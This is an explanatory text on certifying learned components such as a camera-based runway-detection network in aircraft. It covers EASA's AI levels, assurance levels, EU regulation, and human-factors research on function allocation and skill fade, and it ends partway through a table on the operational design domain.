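# Designing AI for aircraft and other safety-critical transport under human oversight

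## Learned components in aircraft and the people who oversee them

The autopilot of a modern airliner follows rules that engineers wrote. It can follow a route, hold an altitude and, at suitably equipped airports, land the aircraft. Manufacturers are now developing learned components, most often neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of handwritten rules. These are difficult for aviation because a person has to supervise a component whose inner workings its own developers cannot fully explain.

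Human oversight means that a person can understand what a system does, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it in time. That person, the operator, may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a driver or a remote supervisor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, calls the operator the "end user". In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked for the human to have a workable role with training, alerting, override and recovery.

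In a visual landing guidance system, a camera in the aircraft's nose films the view ahead during final approach, and a neural network finds the runway in each image. Ordinary software then uses the runway's apparent shape and position to calculate how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. The system either shows this guidance to the pilot or sends it to the autopilot, and the pilot supervises in both cases. EASA includes such a system, studied with the company Daedalean, among the use cases in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024).

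### What changes when behaviour comes from training

In most automatic landings today, the autopilot follows radio signals from transmitters beside the runway. A receiver on board uses the difference between two overlapping signals to measure the aircraft's deviation from the correct path. A control law turns the deviation into a command. In its simplest form, the commanded bank angle is k₁ × (sideways deviation) + k₂ × (rate of change of that deviation), with signs that steer the aircraft back towards the centreline. Engineers choose k₁ and k₂ to meet a written requirement for how closely the aircraft must hold the path, and a reviewer can trace each line of code back to a requirement.

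The reviewer has nothing comparable for the runway-finding network. Its developers collect images and label the runway in each. A cost function measures the difference between the network's output and the label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce that difference. "Find the runway" is a requirement on the whole network, and the reviewer cannot trace it to any single parameter. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting the industry standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as the gap in current certification: people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its low-level design to functional needs.

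A conventional autopilot fails when a part breaks or somebody wrote the wrong rule, but a learned component can also fail when its hardware and supporting code are sound, because the image it receives differs from those in its training set. Snow may cover the runway markings, low sun may glare off wet asphalt, or a taxiway may run parallel to the runway and look much like it. A network built only to output the position of a runway will output a position for any image, even if the image contains no runway. Much of the new assurance work, which EASA calls learning assurance, therefore concerns the training data and how well the model performs in conditions the data doesn't cover.

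Once a network's parameters stop changing, the same image will normally produce the same output. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page of the working group behind the standard, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, in contrast to other avionics software. That wording is misleading for a network with fixed parameters. However, nobody knows in advance which images a flight will bring, or what the network will do with those that no test covered.

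People in aviation disagree about how much of this opacity to tolerate. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their processing, and argues that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control. Taken literally, that test would exclude most neural networks. EASA is more permissive. In Issue 02, it concedes that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" and asks them to deal with the remaining risk by other means. This approach is defensible only if those other means work, and they often include the supervising pilot.

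The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters because test evidence applies only to the parameters that were tested. If the runway network adjusted itself after every landing, the aircraft would be flying a version that the authority had not examined, and two aircraft of the same type might respond differently to the same view. The European texts make the same distinction. Issue 02 covers only models frozen at the time of approval, and the first issue of the industry standard will cover only non-adaptive models trained on labelled data. A manufacturer may still collect images in service and retrain the network on the ground, but the retrained network is a changed design and needs approval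 before it flies.

### Severity and development assurance

Aviation authorities consider what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, and the more harm the failure would cause, the rarer they require it to be. For large aeroplanes, this scale comes from AMC 25.1309, EASA's accepted method for showing that aircraft systems are safe enough. Development assurance levels, which run from A to E, follow the same scale and determine how rigorously developers must specify, review and test a system or an item within it.

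| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
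| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. Roughly a tenth of those were due to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, so the target applies to each condition, not to the whole aircraft. A further rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

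Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it for hardware from the failure rates of parts, but they do not calculate it for software. EASA explains that conventional safety assessment treats only hardware as subject to random failure, and relies on a disciplined development process to keep software errors acceptably unlikely. A learned component fits neither treatment well, because it is software with a measurable error rate, and that rate is usually far higher than one in a billion. If the runway network misplaced the runway in one image per million and processed ten images a second, it would produce an error about every 28 hours of use. A single bad image is harmless if the software around the network discards it, but glare that causes an error in one image may well cause errors in the next hundred.

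Regulators have responded by keeping learned components away from the most dangerous functions. EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning part contains no items at assurance level A or B, and it limits unsupervised learning, which works on unlabelled data, to level D. It also forbids lowering the assurance level of items within that part. SAE International and EUROCAE set a similar limit in their draft industry standard, barring its use where the hazard assessment calls for anything above level C.

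In the runway example, the level C limit matters more than any property of the network. On a clear day, if the guidance appears on a display and the pilot can see the runway, a wrong indication might count as major or less, because the pilot can see the error. If the same network sends the same output to the autopilot in fog, an undetected error close to the ground could be catastrophic. To stay at level C, the designer has to show that something else would catch the error in time. If the designer relies on the pilot for this, the safety case needs evidence that the pilot can notice the error and react in time.

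### EASA's AI levels

EASA grades systems by severity and by how much decision and action people hand over to them. The second scale, in EASA's Issue 02, is based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. In the table, a "go-around" is when an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away.

| AI level | Who decides and acts | What the operator can do | The runway system at this level |
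|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The operator; the system gathers or analyses information | Keeps full authority | A display outlines the runway and shows the deviation from the path; the pilot flies |
| 1B, human assistance | The operator; the system supports the choice between options | Keeps full authority; may reject the advice | The system recommends landing or going around; the pilot chooses |
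| 2A, cooperation | The system acts automatically, under the operator's direction and a fixed division of tasks | Can check every decision and intervene in every action | Camera guidance steers the autopilot to the runway; the pilot can go around at any moment |
| 2B, collaboration | The system makes some decisions itself; the division of tasks shifts in real time | Can intervene in every action, but holds only partial authority | A virtual co-pilot flies the camera-guided approach while the pilot handles a fault, and the two redivide the work as needed |
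| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system | Can override selected decisions, after an alert, where safety requires it | The aircraft lands itself; a remote supervisor can abort the landing after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | The system | Nothing; no operator takes part | None, since the example includes a supervising pilot |

FOR-DEC AI, a product in development from Kairós Aeroespacial, suggests how Level 1B might look in practice. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes how it helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

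For the runway system, the most important boundary is the one between 1B and 2A, which is less clear than the table suggests. A manufacturer might argue that the network only supplies information, which is Level 1A work, and that a conventional autopilot does the steering. Issue 02 partly supports this argument, because it classifies only the system that contains the learned model and excludes tasks that belong to conventional subsystems. It also allows a Level 1 system to carry out some actions automatically, although its overview assigns all Level 1 actions to the operator. But it tells applicants to judge by the high-level task, here landing the aircraft, and to assume the higher level when in doubt. On that reading, camera guidance that drives the autopilot belongs at 2A.

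A system's AI level is fixed for the life of the design and reflects the highest capability the system offers. If a landing guidance system lets the pilot either use the display alone or connect the guidance to the autopilot, the whole system is Level 2A, even on flights where nobody connects the autopilot. Function allocation, the design decision about who does which task and when that changes, can vary within a single flight. EASA now also lists a Level 0 for automated information work with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions, which would exclude landing guidance.

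A failure can be severe even when the AI level is low. A Level 1A display that draws the runway in the wrong place can mislead a pilot in cloud, with consequences as serious as those of a faulty command to the autopilot. EASA therefore uses both AI level and severity to decide how much evidence to demand.

The levels describe the operator's right to intervene, which does not guarantee the ability to do so. At 60 metres above the ground, a typical airliner on approach is about sixteen seconds from touchdown. A pilot at Level 2A has full authority throughout those seconds, but needs some of them to notice the error and work out what it means. EASA still holds the operator accountable for the operation at Level 2. It leaves accountability open only for Level 3, where one person may supervise several aircraft from a distance.

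### Which rules bind

Most of the requirements that bind manufacturers today predate the current interest in AI. For large aeroplanes, the central text on flight-deck design is CS 25.1302. It requires equipment to give the crew clear information at a precision suited to the task, behave predictably and unambiguously, allow the crew to intervene, and help them manage errors as far as practicable. Certification specifications are formally soft law, but once EASA includes them in an aircraft's certification basis, the manufacturer must meet them or show equivalent safety. They apply to the runway system whatever technology it contains, and the requirement for predictable behaviour is harder to meet with a neural network than with a control law.

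The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Its Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override the system, and stop it in a safe state. The last requirement is awkward to apply in flight, since an aircraft on approach cannot halt. Its safe state is another kind of flight, such as a go-around under manual control.

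However, Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few articles apply to the product laws in Section B of Annex I, which include civil aviation, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's aviation regulation so that when the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. This duty falls on the Commission, not the manufacturer, and "taken into account" leaves room for judgement.

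An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, extended the duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, which the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* calls a technical correction. It also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and pure user assistance, convenience or automation does not count. A supplier could describe the runway display as a convenience for the pilot and claim that it falls outside the definition. Ordinary airworthiness rules would still apply to the display, because they depend on the effect of a failure rather than the stated purpose.

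EASA's own AI documents are not yet binding by themselves. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper (March 2024) states that it is not definitive guidance. EASA can still make parts of it binding for a particular design by writing them into that design's special conditions. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already using its first two concept papers in this way. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June 2026, adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The consultation closed on 12 August, and the text remains a proposal.

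EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, of November 2025, is meant to turn this guidance into regulatory material. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA presents it as the response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It covers Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). Comments closed in March 2026, and on 10 September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026, but AVweb's September report still described it as a future step.

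The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also a draft. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming in August 2025 to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026. Once published, the standard would still be voluntary until an authority accepted it as a way of meeting its rules. The FAA's roadmap is a plan for the agency's own work and places no requirements on applicants.

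The first issue of ED-324 will also leave out human factors. EUROCAE lists a separate report on that subject, and both documents are in draft. A company could therefore follow the standard in full for its runway network, but the standard would not give it a method for showing that a pilot would notice the network's errors.

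## Dividing tasks between automation and people

Whether a pilot would notice the runway network's errors depends partly on what else the pilot has to do during the approach. Designers decide those other tasks through function allocation. They have looked for a rule to guide it for more than seventy years, and the best-known early answer was a list.

### Fitts's list

Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts wrote a list comparing people with the machines of the day for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning future equipment for navigation and air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), they judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience from years before, exercising judgement, and reasoning from particular cases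 to a general rule. They judged machines faster, more powerful, and better at routine work, deduction from fixed rules, holding information briefly before erasing it, and doing several things at once.

Some entries were based on measurements. For example, the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and disoriented pilots needed an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling an aircraft by its instruments. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

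Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that they could not foresee what machines people would build, but later designers treated their list as a rule for assigning each task to whichever did it better, person or machine. At the time, people were clearly better at recognising an object from any angle and in any light. The report's example was a driver who knows his own car however dusty it is. Neural networks now do this kind of work. They may even measure an aircraft's position from a runway image more precisely than a pilot can, as long as the image resembles the training data. The pilot may do better when snow covers the runway, and a list with one answer per ability cannot show that the comparison depends on such conditions.

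In the same report, Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down, which is the arrangement most automated aircraft now use. People become inattentive when little happens, and a controller who has to step in needs to know the traffic situation at that moment and shortly before it. The psychologists therefore wanted operators to have active, interesting work, and proposed that machines monitor people. Railways already worked similarly, with people moving the traffic and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. On the same principle, a pilot would fly the landing and the camera system would warn if the aircraft left the path. The committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, expected readers to dispute the claim that people monitor badly, and wrote in the foreword that experiments could settle it.

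### A separate degree of automation for each stage

Landing an aircraft is too large a task to assign as a whole to either automation or people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The designer chooses a degree of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

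| Stage | Low degree of automation on an approach | High degree of automation on an approach |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The pilot looks for the runway through the windscreen | A camera films the view and a network picks out the runway |
| Analysing information | The pilot judges from the runway's apparent shape whether the aircraft is too high or too low | Software calculates the deviation from the path |
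| Deciding | The pilot chooses between landing and going around | Software makes the choice |
| Acting | The pilot moves the controls | The autopilot moves them |

The display version of the runway system and the version connected to the autopilot have the same high degree of automation in the first two stages. They differ in the last stage, so EASA places them at different AI levels. The pilot can keep the decision to land in both versions.

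Sheridan and Verplank devised a finer, ten-step scale for the decision stage in 1978. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts while ignoring the person. At one step near the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person objects within a set time. If the person is distracted, the first computer does nothing and the second goes ahead. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a prototype digital assistant of the second kind, which can take certain actions unless an airport controller vetoes them. For a landing approach, the designer should ask which action is safer if the pilot says nothing. A system that goes around unless the pilot objects will cause some unnecessary go-arounds, but one that continues to land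 unless the pilot objects may continue towards the wrong strip of tarmac.

Parasuraman and colleagues gave designers criteria for choosing degrees of automation, but no formula. The designer proposes a degree for each stage and estimates its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and tendency to become complacent. The designer then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and revises the proposal if the results are poor. This method assumes that someone can predict how a given degree of automation will affect the operator.

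### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted problems with designs in which automation runs the process in normal conditions and a person takes over in abnormal ones. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which become a major source of operating problems. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support.

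Taking over is one of these leftover tasks, and it requires skills that automation weakens. Experienced plant operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshoot and oscillate around it. Bainbridge argued that the fine timing behind this skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process also suffers, because people develop it only by acting and seeing the results, and recall it more easily when they use it often.

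An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly does not have time to do this.

When an operator has to take over from automation, conditions are likely to be harder than in normal operation. Something has usually gone wrong, and the automatic control may have hidden a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer could. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but probably has neither.

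Monitoring is the other leftover task. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A person also cannot check in real time that a computer is deciding correctly if engineers installed it because it decides faster and on more information than a person. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

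Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could perform. Training can help, but operators need more of it as automation improves. Suppose that once in 10,000 approaches, camera guidance fails in a way the pilot must handle. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would meet that failure once in 50 years on average. Pilots therefore have to practice in a simulator, which cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. For those faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

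Some of her premises fit the runway system better than others. A final approach lasts only a few minutes, so the half-hour limit on visual watch applies more to cruising flight. Her remark that operators stop monitoring effectively when automation has worked acceptably for a long time is more worrying for a pilot who has seen hundreds of correct approaches. Her point about checking depends on visibility. On a clear day, a pilot can tell at a glance whether the outline on the display surrounds the runway, but in fog the pilot has nothing to compare it with.

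The tower assistant in the EUROCONTROL paper divides work in the way Bainbridge criticised. It takes over the controller's repetitive tasks, and the controller steps in when an aircraft goes around or fails to leave the runway. This reduces the workload in quiet periods, but it also removes the routine contact through which a controller builds the awareness of traffic needed to step in.

### Which skills fade

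Bainbridge had studies of plant operators but little evidence on airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios while the researchers varied the automation, introduced failures and graded the flying. According to Inside Science, the testers also interrupted the pilots every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about.

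According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary, the pilots flew three phases of flight in three conditions: automatic flight, manual control, and manual control with raw data. In the raw-data condition, they also lost the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. For each combination of phase and condition, the researchers calculated the percentage of tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error, meaning a significant deviation from the required speed, altitude or course.

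Pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised, but the thinking that goes with manual flight held up less well. Pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble when they had to track their position without a map display, work out the next navigational step, or recognise that an instrument had failed. Those who did worse on these tasks tended to report more thoughts unrelated to the flight while the automation was on. Casner compared hand-eye skills to riding a bicycle, which people retain once they have learned it well, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

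These findings support Bainbridge on knowledge and reasoning but count against her on manual control. However, the study was small and tested each pilot at only one period in a career. The researchers had no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation, so they had to infer how much skill the pilots had kept. The study also could not address Bainbridge's worry that later generations of operators may never acquire the manual skills their predecessors brought to automated plants.

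In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) asked 57 Airbus pilots to hand-fly a 45-minute simulated approach and landing on raw data. The pilots came from groups with very different amounts of practice and training, and this difference had a significant effect on their recorded performance.

The two results may be compatible. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas continuous flight recordings can also show a loss of precision that stays within acceptable limits. Haslbeck and colleagues compared groups that differed in experience as well as recent practice, so the effect of practice alone is uncertain. The studies suggest that pilots who use camera guidance every day could still steer to a runway by hand, though perhaps less precisely. They would be more likely to struggle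 to work out where the aircraft is when the outline disappears, or to recognise that the outline surrounds a taxiway. Training should therefore include approaches in which pilots must keep track of their position without the guidance, as well as practice in handling the controls.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation erodes skill and awareness, performance after a failure should get worse as the degree of automation rises. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They used the four-stage model to rank the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it covered a later stage or did more of the work within the same stage.

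Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though the pattern for workload was weaker. Situation awareness and performance after a failure deteriorated, and this harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. They concluded that a designer has to trade routine performance against performance after a failure, because one division of tasks cannot serve both.

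In the runway example, that boundary lies between a display that shows the deviation and a system that recommends landing or going around. EASA classes both as Level 1. On this evidence, a pilot who receives a recommendation may be worse prepared for a failure than one who has to draw a conclusion from the display, even though both have the same authority. The meta-analysis summarised its results by statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

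Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the trade-off with experiments on licensed plant operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. They did not find the predicted pattern, and published the result in 2020 as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. In an earlier reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, they had agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

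Control-room crews might respond to automation differently from people in a laboratory, because they have procedures, alarms, colleagues and years of experience, any of which could make up for what automation takes away. In a laboratory task, one person often watches one automated function with little else to draw on. But experiments with licensed crews are expensive and usually small, so they can miss a real effect. Even if a simulator study in one industry shows no trade-off, there could still be one in a cockpit seconds before touchdown.

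The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues gives designers reason to expect trouble when automation starts choosing actions, though Jamieson and Skraaning give them reason not to treat that expectation as a measurement. A designer of the runway system could use the meta-analysis to decide which versions need the most testing, then run those tests with airline pilots in a full cockpit simulator, with radio calls, checklists and a second crew member.

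### The objection to dividing the work at all

Designers who use Fitts's list, or the scales that followed it, assume that they can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title begins with an abbreviation of "men are better at, machines are better at". The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, comes close to the same assumption when it defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human".

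Dekker and Woods argued that a function changes when it moves from a person to a machine. Somebody has to set up the automation, give it data, interpret what it is doing and coordinate with it, and people change their habits in response. Because new automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, designers cannot treat these as fixed and measure them before allocating tasks.

The camera system is an example. On a radio-beam approach, the pilot tunes the receiver to the runway's published frequency and checks the identifying code the transmitter sends. A camera image carries no such code, so someone has to confirm that the runway in the picture is the one air traffic control assigned, which may be one of two parallel runways. A list of the pilot's old tasks would not include this job in its new form, so a designer who divided up that list would leave it unassigned.

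Bainbridge had similarly criticized assigning tasks by relative ability, because it does not consider how person and computer work together or how the operator maintains skill and motivation. Even Parasuraman and colleagues stated that automation changes human activity and can require new coordination. They still thought that designers could use the stage and degree of automation to help predict its consequences, whereas Dekker and Woods thought that such scales show who does what but miss how the work itself changes. Dekker and Woods urged designers to ask how people and automation can work well together, and to make the automation's activity easy to observe and direct.

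Designers still have to decide what the system will do, since a manufacturer cannot certify an aircraft without specifying its functions, but they can treat the first allocation as a hypothesis. Pilots fly with a prototype, observers record which tasks appear or disappear, and the designers revise the allocation before they freeze it. The objection is weakest at the start of a project, before there is a prototype to observe, because a rough prediction from the four-stage model is then more useful than a warning that the work will change unexpectedly.

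A new procedure could cover the unassigned runway check by requiring the pilot to say "runway confirmed" at a set height, but the callout would add work at a busy moment, and pilots might come to recite it without looking. Bainbridge described the same thing in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, and the operators wrote down numbers without noticing what they were. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cautions against remedies of this kind. It applies Bainbridge's notion of irony, a solution that makes its problem larger, to training, procedures and design as well as automation.

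### Fixed and changing allocation

Tasks may need to be divided differently on a routine approach than on one with an engine fault. One response is to let the division change during the flight. In objective HF-09, EASA asks applicants to design a system that can modify the allocation of tasks, accept a modification from the operator, or both. This is an objective for Level 2B, since the division is fixed at Level 2A.

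In EASA's examples, changes to the division of tasks can be large or small. A pilot might tell the system to handle radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask it to run a single check while the pilot is talking on the radio. EASA expects developers to define the roles in advance. It also expects the pilot and the system to know how well each understands the situation. Airlines might also adapt the division of tasks to their own operations.

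Human factors researchers usually call automation adaptable if the operator changes the division of tasks and adaptive if the system changes it. Adaptive automation needs a trigger, such as an engine failure, a drop in the operator's performance, or an estimate of the operator's mental state. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the origins of adaptive automation and review methods of classifying the operator's mental state. A wrong estimate would give the operator work at a bad moment or take it away without good reason.

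Bainbridge reviewed several early experiments. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. That suggests automation helps most when workload is high. Johannsen and Rouse found that the kind of workload also matters. Pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth during an aircraft emergency, but in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. Chu and Rouse tried a rule in which the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting under manual control, or once three were waiting under autopilot.

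Her review also includes less encouraging results. In a study Ephrath reported, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. Sinaiko observed that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Adaptive designs usually assume instead that busy operators will welcome help.

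There is better evidence for temporarily handing a task back to the operator. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants monitored an automated engine display while they steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation. At first, all groups detected few of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout. The experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, so it does not show how long the benefit would last in an airline career.

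When the division of tasks between automation and people changes during operation, the operator has to know at every moment who is doing what. Enstrom and Rouse made this point in the 1970s, and Bainbridge compared the danger of losing track to that of a human team with no clear division of responsibility. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

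For the runway system, the evidence favours a fixed allocation during the last part of the approach. Earlier in the flight, the pilot has time to choose between the display and the autopilot connection and confirm the choice. Airlines could still apply the 1996 result by asking pilots to fly some approaches in good weather without the guidance. That would vary the allocation from one flight to the next without changing it close to the ground.

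### Allocating the tasks of a camera-guided approach

Designers without a background in human factors need a set order for this work. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European research project, sets out three phases: examining the existing system and its tasks, designing the allocation, and assessing the risks of the result. It uses hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller and smaller tasks, throughout. The version below adds the four-stage model and Bainbridge's concern with the job left to people. It assumes that the autopilot follows camera guidance and that the pilot decides whether to land.

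The designer first lists the tasks needed to reach the goal, in this case landing on the assigned runway. The list should describe the work as it will be done with the new system, including tasks the system creates, such as confirming that the camera has found the right runway. It should also include the radio calls, flap settings and speed checks that compete for the pilot's attention. The designer will probably find more tasks by watching pilots fly with a prototype.

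The designer next chooses how much of each stage to automate. The camera system finds the runway and calculates the deviation, and the autopilot steers. The pilot still decides whether to land or go around, because the evidence from Onnasch and colleagues suggests that failures have worse consequences when automation starts to select actions. The designer should then give a reason for each choice other than that engineers were able to automate the task.

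| Task | Who performs it | Check that does not use the camera | Pilot's job if the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that this is the assigned runway | Pilot | Satellite position compared with the chart | The same |
| Find the runway | Camera and network | The pilot's own view, if the weather allows | Find it by eye |
| Calculate the deviation from the path | Software | Altitude compared with distance to the runway | Judge the path from altitude and distance |
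| Choose between landing and going around | Pilot | A second pilot's judgement | The same, with less information |
| Steer | Autopilot | Heading and attitude instruments | Fly by hand, or command a go-around |

The third step is to ask whether the pilot can check each output independently. The view through the windscreen is a limited check, because fog and glare can obscure the runway from both the pilot and the camera. Altitude and distance readings do not depend on the view. On the usual three-degree descent, an aircraft should be about 210 metres above the runway when it is 4 kilometres from the touchdown point. Comparing the readings with these figures would reveal a false height, but not that the aircraft was lined up with a taxiway. To detect that, the pilot needs a separate source of sideways position. For example, a satellite position accurate to ten metres would distinguish a runway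 from a taxiway 150 metres away.

The pilot also needs enough time to make the check. At a typical approach speed of 70 metres per second, the aircraft descends about 3.7 metres every second. An error that appears at a height of 150 metres leaves about 40 seconds before touchdown, and one that appears at 30 metres leaves about eight. If the pilot can see only 550 metres ahead, the aircraft covers that distance in less than eight seconds. A pilot who is also answering the radio is unlikely to compare altitude, distance and satellite position in that time. The designer then has to give the comparison to software or raise the minimum height for using the guidance.

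The last step is to treat the right-hand column of the table as one job and check whether a pilot could do it. When the network fails, the pilot has to find the runway, judge the path, decide whether to continue and perhaps fly by hand, all at once and with little recent practice. An airline pilot could probably manage this on a clear day at 150 metres. In fog at 60 metres, the only realistic option is to go around, so the designer should limit the pilot's task to that one well-practised manoeuvre and make sure that no part of it needs the camera. If pilots in a simulator still cannot do it reliably, the designer has to change the allocation, because the pilot cannot serve as the safeguard that the safety case requires.

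## Setting and monitoring the limits of a learned component

Software could do some of the pilot's checking if it could detect when the runway network is operating outside the conditions its developers prepared it for. The developers therefore have to list those conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD guides which images they collect, which tests they run and what the aircraft monitors in flight.

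### Writing the ODD

EASA asks applicants to describe operating conditions at two levels. The "operational domain" applies to the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the learned component in more detail. Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out, so readers who move between the two industries need to check which meaning applies.

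For a landing guidance system, the operational domain might list airports, weather and times of day. The operational design domain (ODD) adds properties that affect camera images but that a pilot would not list, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its ranges can also be narrower. If the system is allowed to operate in light rain but developers trained the network only for dry weather, something other than the network has to provide guidance in rain.

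*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an ODD for a network that finds runways in images. The table below uses the paper's limits and adds an illustrative row for the camera.

| Condition | Permitted range | How the aircraft could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) | Satellite position |
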